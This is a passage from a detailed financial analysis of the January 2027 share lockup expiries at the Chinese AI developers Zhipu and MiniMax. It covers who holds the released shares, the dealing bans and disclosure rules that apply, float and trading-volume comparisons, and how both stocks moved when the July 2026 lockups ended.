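| Himalia Holding, a small shareholder | 1.7 | 0.5% |
| **Total** | **61.0** | **19.5%** |

(Rounding accounts for small differences in the sums.)

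So miHoYo accounts for less than a third of the gap. More than a quarter of it is cornerstone shares, which could already be sold in July. miHoYo, IDG and the staff platform hold most of the rest, and they are the holders who might add to the January release.

### Alibaba and miHoYo

Alibaba is MiniMax's largest outside shareholder. Alibaba and Tencent both qualified as sophisticated independent investors (SIIs), but MiniMax named only miHoYo and IDG as its Pathfinder SIIs, so Chapter 18C did not lock up Alibaba's early shares. 钛媒体 included Alibaba among the holders whose shares became free to sell in July.

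The August circular suggests that Alibaba did not sell after the July expiry. Its early stake was 12.52% of the 305.4 million shares that existed at the listing, or 38.2 million shares. According to 钛媒体, it also put US$30 million into the offering as a cornerstone investor, which would have bought about 1.4 million more shares at HK$165, for a total of 39.7 million. MiniMax disclosed that Alibaba held 11.36% of 349.2 million shares on 21 August, six weeks after the expiry, which is also 39.7 million.

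Alibaba's percentage stake fell because MiniMax issued new shares. The number of shares it holds seems not to have changed, although a sale and an equal purchase would produce the same result. Its shares are still part of the overhang, but they shouldn't be counted among those released in January.

The position of miHoYo is less clear. Reports also give different figures for the size of its stake, though these don't conflict. It owns 17.9 million shares through two companies, which was 5.87% of MiniMax at the listing and 5.72% after the underwriters used their options. The 5.24% reported by 钛媒体 covers only the larger of the two holdings.

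The exchange's lockup on miHoYo and IDG ended on 8 July 2026. But MiniMax said in a footnote to the March announcement that both had also given voluntary lockup undertakings, and referred readers to the prospectus for details. 钛媒体 reported that the two would remain locked up until January 2027. The count of 146 million is consistent with that report because it excludes both from the July expiry.

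There are two reasons to doubt this. First, twelve months was the exchange's original lockup for these investors, and 钛媒体 used the outdated lockup period for the founders, so it may have done the same for miHoYo and IDG. Second, the count of 153 million seems to treat IDG as already free, so the sources that left miHoYo out of the July expiry apparently disagree about IDG.

钛媒体 also reported an October release that other accounts don't mention. It put the July release at 44.85% of the company and said another 18.65% would follow in October. The total, 63.5%, matches to one decimal place the share held at listing by all early holders other than the founders' own companies. Those holders include miHoYo, IDG and the staff platform.

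If that match is not a coincidence, 钛媒体 counted some shares twice, once as unlocking by October and again as unlocking in January. It would also mean that every early holder except the founders could sell before January. The October date is weak evidence, because it comes only from this article, which did not name the holders. But it is a reason not to treat the higher January figures as the likely ones.

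### The January count

The last uncertain holding is that of the staff platform, MiniMax Gene, which holds 20.9 million shares for employees' options. Of these shares, 5.4 million are for options belonging to Yun, Zhao and Zhou. Those 5.4 million are already included in the directors' total, and they stay locked until 8 January even if the directors exercise the options earlier.

The other 15.5 million shares are for everyone else. Chapter 18C doesn't lock up ordinary employees' shares, and MiniMax did not list these among the shares under the exchange's lockup. HSBC also expected employees' shares to become sellable in July. But 刘 wrote that the July release did not involve employee holdings. That would be true if the platform had agreed to a longer lockup. It may also only mean that few employees had exercised their options yet.

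| | Shares (million) | Of 313.6 million, before July | Of 349.2 million, after July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: the four executive directors | 91.5 | 29.2% | 26.2% |
| With miHoYo and IDG | 117.3 | 37.4% | 33.6% |
| High: with the rest of the staff platform as well | 132.8 | 42.3% | 38.0% |

The low figure is better supported because the company has published both the holdings and the date. The high figure is correct only if miHoYo, IDG and the staff platform all have contractual lockups that end in January. Even then, it is a maximum, because employees can't sell shares under options that haven't vested or been exercised.

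Converting all the bonds MiniMax issued in July would create another 19.4 million shares, making the low and high figures 24.8% and 36.0% of the company. Yan controls 86% of the shares in the low figure and 60% of those in the high one.

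## What can still stop a released holder from selling, and how sales become visible

MiniMax's four executive directors probably can't sell any shares in January 2027, even though their lockup ends on the 8th. The Hong Kong exchange bars directors from trading their company's shares in the weeks before annual results, and MiniMax published its last results early. Zhipu's directors may have up to three weeks in which to sell, but the shares they own directly can't trade in Hong Kong. The outside investors who own 168.3 million listed Zhipu shares face neither limit, and many of them can sell without filing any notice.

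| Shares coming out of lockup | Million | Can the holders sell them in Hong Kong in January? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu: outside investors' H shares | 168.3 | Yes |
| Zhipu: employee platforms' H shares | 10.0 | Only until the ban before results begins |
| Zhipu: unlisted shares | 224.5 | No, unless a conversion goes through first |
| MiniMax: the four executive directors | 91.5 | Probably not |
| MiniMax: miHoYo, IDG and the staff platform | 41.3 | Yes, if not sold already, apart from unvested options |

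### The ban before annual results

The Model Code, an appendix to the Listing Rules on directors' dealings in their own company's shares, bars a director from dealing on the day the company publishes its annual results and during the 60 days before. If the company publishes less than 60 days after its financial year ends, the ban starts at the year end instead. Both companies' financial years end on 31 December, so the date of the results determines how much of January is left for directors to deal in.

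| Results published in 2027 | Ban begins | January trading days left at Zhipu | At MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March or earlier | 1 January | 0 | 0 |
| 12 March | 11 January | 1 | 0 |
| 19 March | 18 January | 6 | 5 |
| 31 March, the deadline | 30 January | 16 | 15 |

MiniMax announced a reclassification on 13 March 2026 that was based on its 2025 revenue, so it had presumably published its last annual results by then. On the same timetable, the next ban would begin by 11 January, the first day the directors could otherwise trade, and last through the day of the results. The 91.5 million shares would therefore become sellable in March.

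MiniMax could publish its results later this time, and a delay of two or three weeks would give Yan and his colleagues a window to sell. Outsiders may not know in January whether they will have that window, because a company has to give only about seven business days' notice of the board meeting that approves its results.

The ban also covers dealings by companies and trusts whose holdings count as the director's own under Hong Kong's disclosure law. It therefore applies to Yan's holding companies, and should also apply to Zhipu's two employee platforms, since Liu Debing controls them. "Dealing" includes pledging shares and transferring them for nothing, so during those weeks Yan couldn't borrow against his stake or hand over the shares he has promised to staff.

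A director with a pressing financial commitment can ask for an exception, but must show that selling is the only reasonable way to meet it. Outside the ban, a director still needs written clearance for each sale and may not sell while holding inside information. That could matter at Zhipu, which is preparing a second listing.

Tang Jie, Zhipu's largest individual shareholder, is not on the board list in Zhipu's *于2026年11月13日举行之临时股东会投票表决结果* (2026), the results of its November shareholder meeting. So the directors' ban doesn't apply to him automatically, though companies must set similar rules for staff who are likely to have inside information. The ban doesn't cover outside investors either, but insider dealing law applies to everyone. Legend Capital's funds, for example, can't trade on anything confidential that its partner Li Jiaqing learns as a member of Zhipu's board.

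### The 25% cap at Zhipu

Once the one-year ban ends, Article 160 still caps sales by Zhipu's directors and senior managers at 25% of their holdings a year. The same article bans them from transferring any shares for six months after they leave, so resigning is not a quick way to avoid the cap. If the 25% applies each year to the remaining shares, a director who sells the maximum every year still has about 32% of the original holding after four years.

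The cap will hardly matter in January. Zhipu's *于2026年6月22日举行之年度股东会投票表决结果* (2026), the results of its annual shareholder meeting, lists the direct holdings of Liu, Zhang Peng and Li Juanzi, a non-executive director. Together they hold 4.7 million shares, all unlisted. Even if they converted them all into H shares, they could sell only about 1.2 million in the first year.

On a plain reading, the cap covers shares a director holds but not shares held by a partnership the director runs. It would therefore not apply to Beijing Lianpai's 34.0 million shares or the employee platforms' 66.7 million. The 25% limit would then give buyers little protection against selling by insiders.

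### The planned Shanghai listings

Both companies want a second listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, and regulators have made that easier. *China opens STAR Market pathway for AI model firms amid funding race* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that the CSRC was extending the board's fifth listing standard to developers of large language models. *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US* (Shen, 2026) reported that the exchange's move was aimed at "high-quality" AI firms with little revenue so far.

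Zhipu is further along toward a mainland listing. In June, its board approved a plan to raise 15 billion yuan, including 12 billion to develop its general-purpose models, according to 财经网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026). Before a mainland listing, a securities firm prepares the company and the regulator checks the work, a process called "guidance". In July, Zhipu denied press reports that it had withdrawn its guidance filing and pointed out that the CSRC's website showed the guidance as complete, according to 第一财经's *智谱：媒体称撤回A股辅导备案报道失实* (2026).

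After guidance, a company must still pass the exchange's review, register with the CSRC and carry out the offering. Zhipu's monthly share return for November, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), lists only H shares and unlisted shares, so the company had not issued any Shanghai shares by the end of that month. In June, shareholders confirmed related-party transactions up to March alongside the Shanghai plan, and in November they confirmed those up to 30 September. The November confirmation is a small sign that Zhipu was still pursuing the plan, because a company updating a listing application would need one, though Zhipu might have had other reasons.

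The fall in the share price has made the plan harder to carry out. Shareholders approved at most 38.8 million new shares, not counting an over-allotment option. To raise 15 billion yuan from that many shares, Zhipu would have to sell them at about 387 yuan each, or roughly HK$450. Zhipu was trading at HK$323.60 on the morning of 20 November, according to 每日经济新闻's *智谱港股跌超10%* (2026). Unless Shanghai investors paid about 40% more than that, Zhipu would have to raise less or ask shareholders to approve a larger issue. The approval expires on 22 June 2027.

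MiniMax signed its guidance agreement on 29 May, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch*, so it started the process later.

A STAR listing would bring new lockups, which run from the first day of trading in Shanghai:

- **Ordinary existing holders:** one year.
- **Controlling shareholders:** three years.
- **Insiders of a company that is still losing money:** no sales of their old shares until it makes a profit, or until three full financial years have passed. This covers controlling shareholders, directors, senior managers and core technical staff.

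At Zhipu, these lockups would apply mainly to the unlisted half of the shares. When a company with H shares lists on the mainland, its unlisted shares normally become mainland-listed A shares, while its H shares keep trading in Hong Kong. The Shanghai plan therefore does little to restrict sales of the 168.3 million H shares that outside investors can sell in January. But it lets owners of unlisted shares choose between converting them into H shares, which they could sell fairly soon, and waiting for the Shanghai listing, where they might get a better price but would be locked up for at least another year.

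MiniMax has no unlisted domestic shares, so its outside investors could probably keep selling in Hong Kong. But Yan, as controlling shareholder, would have to expect a new lockup of several years, which gives him a reason to sell some shares beforehand. The STAR Market also expects control of a company to have been stable for two years, and heavy selling by the founder just before an application would look bad, so he has reason to keep any sale small.

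### Who has a reason to sell

Zhipu's share price in late November was 89% below its June peak, yet everyone who bought before the listing still had a gain. The table converts yuan at about HK$1.17 each, the rate implied by Zhipu's September bond issue.

| When the holder bought Zhipu shares | Price paid | HK$323.60 as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| Series A round, 2021 | 6.65 yuan (about HK$7.80) | 41 |
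| Last private round, 2025 | 60.52 yuan (about HK$71) | 4.6 |
| Share offering, January 2026 | HK$116.20 | 2.8 |
| July placement | About HK$1,590 | 0.2 |
| September placement | HK$714 | 0.45 |

The last two groups have lost more than half their money and may keep their shares in the hope that the price recovers. The holders released in January fall in the first two rows or between them.

**Venture funds** have the clearest reason to sell. A fund that paid HK$7.80 a share has a large gain at almost any plausible price, and its managers get little credit for waiting while that gain shrinks. Their funds' deadlines are another reason to sell. 岑智勇, an analyst quoted by 李隽 before the July expiry, thought large gains were in themselves an incentive to sell. But a manager whose fund has several years left may prefer to sell in stages. Some funds may also distribute the shares to their own investors,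 who then decide whether to sell.

**State funds** are harder to predict. Local governments often invest to bring an industry to their district, and selling in the first week doesn't help with that. Selling state assets may also require internal approvals. But the eight government-backed funds bought in the last private round, so their gains are much smaller than those of the early venture funds. An official who has watched a gain of more than 40-fold shrink to less than fivefold may sell to avoid having to explain the loss of the rest.

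Before the July expiry, institutions with nearly 70% of the Zhipu shares due for release said they were optimistic about the company and would keep holding. The figure appears in the headline of 财新网's *智谱基石解禁首日涨13% 近七成解禁股份对应投资者表态长期持有* (2026). The day before the expiry, 每日经济新闻 attributed it to unnamed people familiar with the matter and said the institutions included national strategic funds, local government funds and funds of large state companies.

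Those statements are weak evidence about what holders will do in January. They covered the cornerstone investors' 25.7 million shares, not the 178.3 million older H shares, and a statement of confidence doesn't contractually prevent a sale. At MiniMax, 证券时报 reported similar statements from more than 80% of the pre-IPO and cornerstone investors, including IDG and miHoYo. Both had at least said they meant to stay, whatever their contracts require in January.

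**Corporate partners** can have business reasons to keep a stake. Meituan and the machine-vision company Luster had to abstain when Zhipu's shareholders voted on related-party transactions in June, because they had a material interest in them. But a partner doesn't need 17.2 million shares to remain a customer or supplier, and Meituan could sell a good part of its stake and still be a large shareholder. Alibaba apparently kept all its MiniMax shares through the July expiry, which is better evidence of willingness to hold than any statement, but only for Alibaba.

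**Employees** may sell to pay tax or because too much of their wealth is in one stock. When staff of listed companies exercise an option, China generally taxes them on the difference between the market price that day and the price they pay for the share. Suppose a MiniMax engineer pays almost nothing to exercise an option when the share is worth HK$300. At the top rate of 45%, the tax is HK$135. If the share then falls to HK$150, the engineer still owes the same tax and has almost nothing left after paying it. Selling some shares on the day of exercise avoids that risk.

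At Zhipu, staff with interests in the two employee platforms generally owe tax when the partnership sells, so the tax doesn't push them to sell beforehand. Newer staff awards are too small to matter much. According to Zhipu's November return, unvested awards covered 1.2 million H shares, about 0.25% of the company, and employees can't sell those shares until the awards vest.

### What the disclosure rules catch

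Directors must report every change in their holdings within three business days, and the exchange publishes the notices, which give the number of shares and the price. If Yan sells, investors will know within days. Liu would also have to report any sale by Zhipu's employee platforms.

Other holders must report only if they own at least 5% of a class of voting shares. They must file again whenever their stake crosses a whole percentage point above that level, and when it falls below 5%.

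For Zhipu, the relevant class is the H shares, which numbered 263.1 million at the end of November, so the threshold is about 13.2 million shares. At HK$323.60 a share, an investor could own HK$4.2 billion of them and sell them all without filing a notice.

Meituan shows how much even a large holder can sell quietly. Its 17.2 million shares are 6.5% of the H shares:

1. It could sell 1.4 million shares before its stake fell below 6% and it had to file.
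2. After selling 4.1 million in all, it would fall below 5% and file a last notice.
3. It could then sell the remaining 13.1 million without telling anyone.

Meituan, the Legend Capital funds and the employee platforms together own 54.3 million of the 178.3 million H shares released in January. If they sell heavily, at least part of the selling should appear in notices, assuming Legend Capital has to count its funds together. Most of the other 124 million shares belong to holders below the threshold. The disclosure rules therefore make sales much more visible at MiniMax, where directors own all the shares in the low count, than at Zhipu.

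### What clearing balances show

HKEX also publishes daily how many shares of a company each participant holds in CCASS, Hong Kong's central clearing system. The participants are brokers, banks and custodians, so the list might include Morgan Stanley but not the fund whose shares it holds. Trades settle after two trading days, so a sale on Friday, 8 January would first change the balances on Tuesday, 12 January.

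A holder may keep shares in its own name on the company's register, outside CCASS, and deposit them with a broker when it wants to be able to trade. This deposit raises the total number of shares in CCASS. When the holder sells, the shares usually move from its broker to the buyer's, and the total stays the same.

Depositing shares with a broker is only a sign that a holder is getting ready to sell. 证券时报 reported that several of MiniMax's early investors did this before the July expiry, but an investor may also deposit shares for safekeeping, to lend them out or to use them as collateral. A fall in one broker's balance doesn't prove a sale either, because a client can move its account to another bank.

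Some real sales also don't show up in CCASS. If the buyer and seller use the same broker, that broker's balance doesn't change. A fund whose shares are already with a large custodian can sell without making a deposit first, and the custodian's other clients' trades may hide the sale. The best evidence of a sale is a large deposit followed by a fall of similar size in the same broker's balance, with heavy trading on the days in between.

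### Block trades and conversions

A holder with millions of shares may prefer to sell them in one block. A bank finds institutional buyers, often overnight and at a discount, and the financial press usually reports the terms by morning. But the seller has no general duty to announce the deal unless it is a director or its holding crosses one of the disclosure thresholds. The press may never report small blocks, or shares that a broker sells gradually over several weeks.

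A sale by an existing holder can be confused with a placement by the company. In September, Zhipu sold 21.97 million new H shares at HK$714 each, according to 第一财经's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026). The money went to Zhipu, and no early investor sold shares in the placement. Zhipu then had to report the new shares in a next-day disclosure return, a form that covers changes in a company's own share count. Sales by existing holders never appear in these returns, however large the sales are.

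Conversions of unlisted shares are easier to track because they change the number of H shares. The November return confirms the total of 487.6 million shares that Google's October figures implied. It also shows the same 224,528,485 unlisted shares as in February, so no holder had completed a conversion by 30 November. A request could still have been under way.

Zhipu's return for December is due before trading opens on 8 January, the morning its lockup ends. If it shows that the number of unlisted shares has fallen and the number of H shares has risen by the same amount, more than 178.3 million older shares can trade that day. This change would only make the holders' shares sellable, so outsiders would still have to check the notices and the CCASS balances to see whether they sell.

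## How large the released shares are against the market

On 8 January 2027, about twice as many Zhipu shares will become available for sale in Hong Kong as already trade there. At MiniMax, the four executive directors' shares equal about a third of the existing free float. At early December prices, the released Zhipu shares are worth about HK$61 billion and the MiniMax directors' shares about HK$12 billion. Selling all the released Zhipu shares would take nearly nine months if those sales made up a tenth of daily trading.

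Headline figures are usually the released shares' value in Hong Kong dollars, which is the most misleading of these measures because it changes with the share price even when the number of shares that can be sold stays the same.

### What the shares are worth

Zhipu's 178.3 million released shares were worth HK$61.3 billion at HK$344, roughly the closing price on Monday, 7 December. 第一财经's *港股AI概念股走高 智谱大涨15%* (2026) reported the stock up 15% at HK$395.20 the next morning, which implies that close. The rise added about HK$9 billion to the value of the released shares.

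MiniMax's current price is less certain. The stock stood at HK$97.40 on 23 November, the day it hit a record low (东方财富网, *MINIMAX-W(00100)早盘跌超7%*, 2026). It rose more than 19% on 3 December (第一财经, *港股收盘丨恒指跌0.56% MINIMAX涨超19%*, 2026) and more than 17% the next day (第一财经, *港股收盘丨恒指跌1.17% MINIMAX-W收涨超17%*, 2026). If the price had barely changed between 23 November and 2 December, those gains took it to about HK$136. The calculations below use that estimate.

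The low and high cases in the table use the share counts from the earlier sections. Zhipu's high case adds its unlisted shares, and MiniMax's adds the shares held by miHoYo, IDG and the staff platform.

| Price per share | Low case (HK$ billion) | High case (HK$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu at its June peak, HK$2,980 | 531 | 1,200 |
| Zhipu at HK$500 | 89 | 201 |
| Zhipu on 7 December, HK$344 | 61 | 139 |
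| MiniMax at its March peak, HK$1,330 | 122 | 177 |
| MiniMax on 4 December, about HK$136 | 12 | 18 |
| MiniMax on 23 November, HK$97.40 | 9 | 13 |

The often-repeated 40% of Zhipu is therefore worth about HK$89 billion at HK$500 a share and about HK$530 billion at the peak price. Lee's *From scarcity to execution* gives Zhipu's price as HK$1,097 on 12 June, and 虎嗅's *智谱六个月内市值突破万亿港元，同期MiniMax股价腰斩* (2026) dates the peak to ten days later. In those ten days, the value of the locked H shares rose from HK$196 billion to HK$531 billion.

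In the low cases, the January expiry releases about 50% more shares than July's, but they are worth less, so comparing the two by value is misleading. Chan (2026), in *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*, put the July expiry at about 176 million shares of the two companies, worth HK$90 billion. The January low cases add up to 270 million shares worth HK$74 billion.

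### Against the shares that already trade

The free float is a better yardstick, provided it is up to date. Subtracting the 178.3 million shares still under lockup from the 263.1 million H shares in Zhipu's November return leaves a float of 84.8 million, or 17% of the company:

**178.3 million released shares ÷ 84.8 million already trading = 2.1**

The January expiry would therefore roughly triple the float. Older articles give much smaller floats because they predate the end of the cornerstone investors' lockup and Zhipu's sale of about 42 million new shares in two placements. Lee counted 11.74 million tradable Zhipu shares in June, and 虎嗅's *智谱解禁日大涨13%，MiniMax大跌近18%* (2026) put both companies' floats below 3% before July. Those figures match the basic offerings minus the cornerstone shares, and exclude the extra shares that the underwriters later sold. Dividing the January release by Lee's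 figure would give an outdated ratio of 15.

For MiniMax, the company's monthly return for October, *截至二零二六年十月三十一日止月份之股份发行人的证券变动月报表* (2026), lists 271.4 million Class A shares and 81.1 million Class B shares. The directors hold all the Class B shares and 10.4 million of the Class A shares, so the float is about 261 million in the low case:

**91.5 million released shares ÷ 261 million already trading = 0.35**

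In the high case, the shares held by miHoYo, IDG and the staff platform are still locked, so the existing float is also smaller, at 220 million shares, and the ratio is 0.60. But 虎嗅 reported in June that a second release in October would take MiniMax's float to about 65%, which fits 钛媒体's later report of an October release. The two reports may share a source, but having both makes the high case somewhat less likely.

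MiniMax's ratio is also a little too low, because it includes Alibaba's 39.7 million shares, which are free to trade but seem not to have been sold. Without them, the low-case ratio rises from 0.35 to 0.41.

Zhipu's total market value was almost half of Alibaba's on 2 July, but fund manager 李泽铭, quoted by 李隽 that day, said the AI developers' tradable shares were worth far less than Alibaba's or Tencent's.

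### Against daily trading

Owners of the existing float may have no wish to trade, so it also helps to compare the release with the number of shares that change hands each day. The formula is:

**Days needed = (released shares × fraction sold) ÷ (daily volume × sellers' share of that volume)**

Holders can't supply all of the trading volume, because the price would probably collapse if they tried. Selling a tenth of the volume would be fairly patient, and selling a fifth would be more aggressive.

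Daily volume is the least reliable input because the financial press mostly reports turnover on unusual days. On 13 November, when Zhipu was down 9%, HK$3.24 billion of its stock had traded by 1:39 pm, according to 东方财富网's *智谱(02513)盘中跌超10% 成交额超32亿港元* (2026). At that day's range of prices, this was between 6.9 and 7.9 million shares. A little over two-fifths of the session remained, so a full day at that pace would be about 13 million shares. An ordinary day is probably quieter, so 10 million is a reasonable working figure.

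About 5.8 million MiniMax shares, worth HK$562 million, had traded by 10:53 am on 23 November. About three-quarters of the session remained, but trading is often heaviest near the open, and a record low can attract extra trading. A working estimate of 15 million shares a day allows for both. An average over at least 20 trading days would be more reliable. If the true daily average is half the estimate, the numbers of days given below would double.

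| | Zhipu, low | Zhipu, high | MiniMax, low | MiniMax, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released shares (million) | 178.3 | 402.8 | 91.5 | 132.8 |
| Part of the company | 36.6% | 82.6% | 26.0% | 37.7% |
| Multiple of the existing float | 2.1 | 4.8 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Trading days at 10% of volume | 178 | 403 | 61 | 89 |
| Trading days at 20% of volume | 89 | 201 | 31 | 44 |

Few people expect every holder to sell everything, so the next table gives the value of smaller sales and the number of trading days they would take if they made up 10% or 20% of trading volume.

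| | 10% of released shares sold | 30% sold | All sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, low | HK$6.1 billion; 18 or 9 days | HK$18.4 billion; 53 or 27 days | HK$61.3 billion; 178 or 89 days |
| Zhipu, high | HK$13.9 billion; 40 or 20 days | HK$41.6 billion; 121 or 60 days | HK$138.6 billion; 403 or 201 days |
| MiniMax, low | HK$1.2 billion; 6 or 3 days | HK$3.7 billion; 18 or 9 days | HK$12.4 billion; 61 or 31 days |
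| MiniMax, high | HK$1.8 billion; 9 or 4 days | HK$5.4 billion; 27 or 13 days | HK$18.1 billion; 89 or 44 days |

Ten percent of the released Zhipu shares is 17.8 million shares, worth HK$6.1 billion. That is less than two days' total trading, and holders selling gradually could sell that many in about a month. Selling 30% at the same pace would take until late March. In MiniMax's low case, selling would probably start in March rather than January, because directors are banned from dealing before annual results.

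By midday on 10 July, 8.7 million MiniMax shares worth HK$2.37 billion had traded, according to Now財經's *00100 MINIMAX-W 個股報價*. Measured in shares, the directors' stake equals more than ten such mornings of trading. Dividing the stake's HK$12.4 billion value by the July turnover gives only about five, because the stake is valued at December's price, which is roughly half of July's. The calculation should therefore use shares throughout, or money figures from the same date.

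Volume also jumps when there is news. On 4 December, MiniMax's turnover passed HK$1 billion in the first three minutes of trading, by 9:33 am, according to 上海证券报's *港股MINIMAX-W盘中一度涨超40%* (2026). That was nearly twice the turnover in the first 83 minutes on 23 November. A holder could more easily sell without drawing attention on a day like that.

### Sales that bypass daily trading

The number of days matters little if a holder sells a large block directly to institutions. Both companies sold new shares this way in July, and an early investor could sell existing shares the same way.

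Zhipu offered 19.8 million shares at 7% to 13% below that day's close, according to 鲍 in *解禁日“不跌反涨”近13%后，智谱折价配售315亿港元*, and sold them at about the bottom of that range. MiniMax sold 35.6 million shares at HK$268 each, 9.9% below the previous close. 金融界 reported that the buyers of MiniMax's shares and bonds included more than 20 long-term and sovereign funds. Each company sold its shares in a single deal, whereas selling them at 10% of the working volumes above would take 20 trading days for Zhipu and 24 for MiniMax.

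The seller accepts a discount in exchange for a fast sale, and other shareholders may see the market price fall towards the placement price the next morning. A block sale therefore replaces weeks of steady selling with one visible price drop, but it doesn't remove the pressure on the price. The buyer may also resell the shares later.

Placements can absorb only a limited amount of stock. Zhipu's September placement, its largest by number of shares, was 22 million shares, so selling the 178.3 million shares would take about eight deals of that size. The funds that bought in July and September have lost money and would probably ask for a bigger discount next time.

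The companies' convertible bonds are a smaller concern for now. Zhipu's could convert into 26.4 million new shares at HK$892.50 each and MiniMax's into 19.4 million at HK$335, but both conversion prices are about two and a half times the market price, so bondholders have little reason to convert. If that is still true when the bonds mature in 2027, the companies will have to repay them in cash and might sell new shares to raise the money.

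### Index funds

Some funds have to buy a stock when its weight in an index rises. On 8 June, both companies joined the Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks large technology stocks in Hong Kong, according to 财新's *解禁期临近 智谱、MiniMax两周时间股价接近腰斩* (2026). 证券时报 reported that they also joined the broader Hang Seng Composite Index.

These indexes weight companies by the value of their free float, so locked shares don't count. Zhipu's existing float is worth HK$29 billion at HK$344 a share. If the index compiler counted all the released H shares, the float would rise to HK$91 billion and the company's weight could triple.

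Index funds would still buy only a small part of the release. If they owned 3% of the float of every company in the index, they would need to buy 5.3 million shares when Zhipu's float grows by 178.3 million. If holders wanted to sell all the released shares, they would have to find other buyers for the remaining 173 million.

The timing of index funds' purchases doesn't help much either. Sellers can start on 8 January, but the compiler normally changes index weights at quarterly reviews, and the first regular change after the expiry is in March. Some investors may buy before then in the hope of selling to the index funds later.

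The effect at MiniMax should be slight, because index compilers normally leave directors' holdings out of the float even after a lockup ends. Yan's shares would count only after he sold them.

Both stocks joined the index in June, and index funds had to buy them around 8 June. Even so, by Lee's figures, Zhipu fell 45% and MiniMax 53% from their intraday highs between 29 May and 12 June.

### Mainland buyers

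Mainland investors have been able to buy Zhipu shares through Stock Connect since 8 June. On 30 November, they bought HK$430 million more of its stock than they sold, according to 窦 (2026), in *智谱盘中涨超10% 德银首予“买入”评级*. That was 8% of their net buying across the Hong Kong market that day, and it put Zhipu among the most active stocks in the programme.

If mainland investors kept buying at that rate, they would need 14 trading days to absorb 10% of the released shares and 143 to absorb all of them. But one busy day's net purchases are a poor guide to the next month, and mainland investors can also start selling. Zhipu was in Stock Connect throughout its 88% fall from the June peak. The change in mainland investors' total holdings over several weeks is better evidence. Those holdings appear in CCASS under China's central securities depository.

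MiniMax had to wait longer because its founders' shares carry extra votes. The rules required it to have been listed for six months and 20 trading days, with an average market value of at least HK$20 billion and total turnover of at least HK$6 billion. 证券时报 reported in July that institutions expected it to qualify on 6 August at the earliest.

MiniMax should have passed the two size tests easily. Even after its July fall, it was worth more than three times the minimum, and it had traded over a third of the required turnover in a single morning. Inclusion in August was therefore likely, but readers can confirm this in the exchanges' list of eligible stocks before counting on mainland buyers in January.

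### Short sellers

A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. Borrowing Zhipu and MiniMax shares was very expensive in May because so few were available. Yu and Vishnoi reported annual borrowing costs of about 39% of the shares' value for MiniMax and 27% for Zhipu, against 0.25% for an ordinary, heavily traded stock. At the 39% rate, shorting MiniMax from mid-May until the January expiry would have cost about 26%, so the price would have had to fall by that much before the seller made any money.

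Investors had few other ways to bet on a fall. For each stock, banks had issued at least 26 call warrants, which gain value when the price rises, but very few put warrants, which gain value when it falls.

Short positions at each company were below 4% of all shares. The floats were only about 4% of Zhipu's shares and 5% of MiniMax's, so the short positions in Zhipu could have been nearly as large as its entire float.

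MiniMax shares should have become much easier to borrow since July, because the company's float has grown about 15-fold. Zhipu's float has grown fivefold, and the January expiry could triple it. The scenarios above leave out short selling, which the expiry would make easier because funds that keep their Zhipu shares can lend them to short sellers. Pressure on the price could therefore rise even if none of the holders whose shares are released sell.

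Short sellers also have to buy the shares back eventually. 李泽铭 said in Now財經's *ＭＩＮＩＭＡＸ否極泰來？* (2026) that MiniMax's jump on 3 December probably came from short sellers buying back shares to take profits after rumours of a new model, and that the business had not visibly improved. Investors who have shorted either stock ahead of January may buy when the lockups end, which would absorb some of the new supply.

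### Other Hong Kong releases in January

The same one-year rule applies to other mainland companies that listed in January 2026, including two chip designers likely to appeal to the same investors as Zhipu. Biren listed on 2 January, so its early holders can first sell their H shares on Monday, 4 January 2027. Iluvatar CoreX listed on 8 January, so its early holders can first sell on the same Friday as Zhipu's. Six-month lockups on cornerstone investors in companies that listed in July 2026 also expire in January 2027.

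Many of these holders will be looking for the same buyers, because a fund that wants more Chinese AI stock in January can choose between several sellers. The companies may also compete with them by selling shares through placements. Before the July expiry, which came at the start of a record wave of lockup expiries, Stevan Tam of the brokerage Fulbright Financial told Chan that large placements could add to the selling pressure. Zhipu and MiniMax both announced large placements within two days of their lockups ending.

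## What happened when the first lockups ended in July 2026

Zhipu's share price rose 13% on 8 July 2026, the first day its cornerstone investors could sell. MiniMax's fell 18% the next day, when its cornerstone investors and most of its early backers became free to sell. By 17 July Zhipu had also fallen, to 31% below its 7 July price, and MiniMax had lost 39% in three sessions.

The July expiry is the best available indication of what may happen in January because it involved the same two companies, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other events. Both companies sold new shares within two days of their lockups ending, and AI stocks fell sharply the following week after a rival released a new model.

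| Date | Zhipu close (HK$) | MiniMax close (HK$) | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | 1,097 | 396 | End of a two-week fall in both stocks |
| 2 July | 1,754 (down 17%) | 356.80 (down 15%) | Report that Meta plans to sell spare computing power |
| 8 July | 1,825 (up 13.35%) | 362.60 | Zhipu's cornerstone investors can sell |
| 9 July | 2,032 (up 11.3%) | 297.40 (down 17.98%) | MiniMax's holders can sell; Zhipu announces a placement |
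| 10 July | 1,640 (down 19.29%) | 268.60 (down 9.68%) | MiniMax announces a placement and convertible bonds |
| 13 July | – | 222.60 (down 17.13%) | Zhipu completes its placement |
| 17 July | 1,107 (down 28.49%) | – | AI stocks fall after the launch of Kimi K3 |

(Zhipu's close on 9 July and MiniMax's on 8 July follow from the next day's price or percentage change.)

### The falls in June

Both stocks lost about half their value in the two weeks to 12 June, when investors were already thinking about the July expiries. On 9 June, 鞭牛士's *智谱和MiniMax大跌超8%* (2026) attributed that day's falls to the coming expiries, although it counted only 11.99 million Zhipu shares due for release, less than half the real number.

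The overhang may explain part of the June fall, but it doesn't explain the rise that followed. By 22 June Zhipu had climbed to its peak of HK$2,980, 2.7 times its price ten days earlier, even though the expiry was closer and just as large. If fear of the expiry had halved the price in early June, that fear must have vanished quickly. Zhipu's new model, GLM-5.2, came out in June and probably had more to do with the rise.

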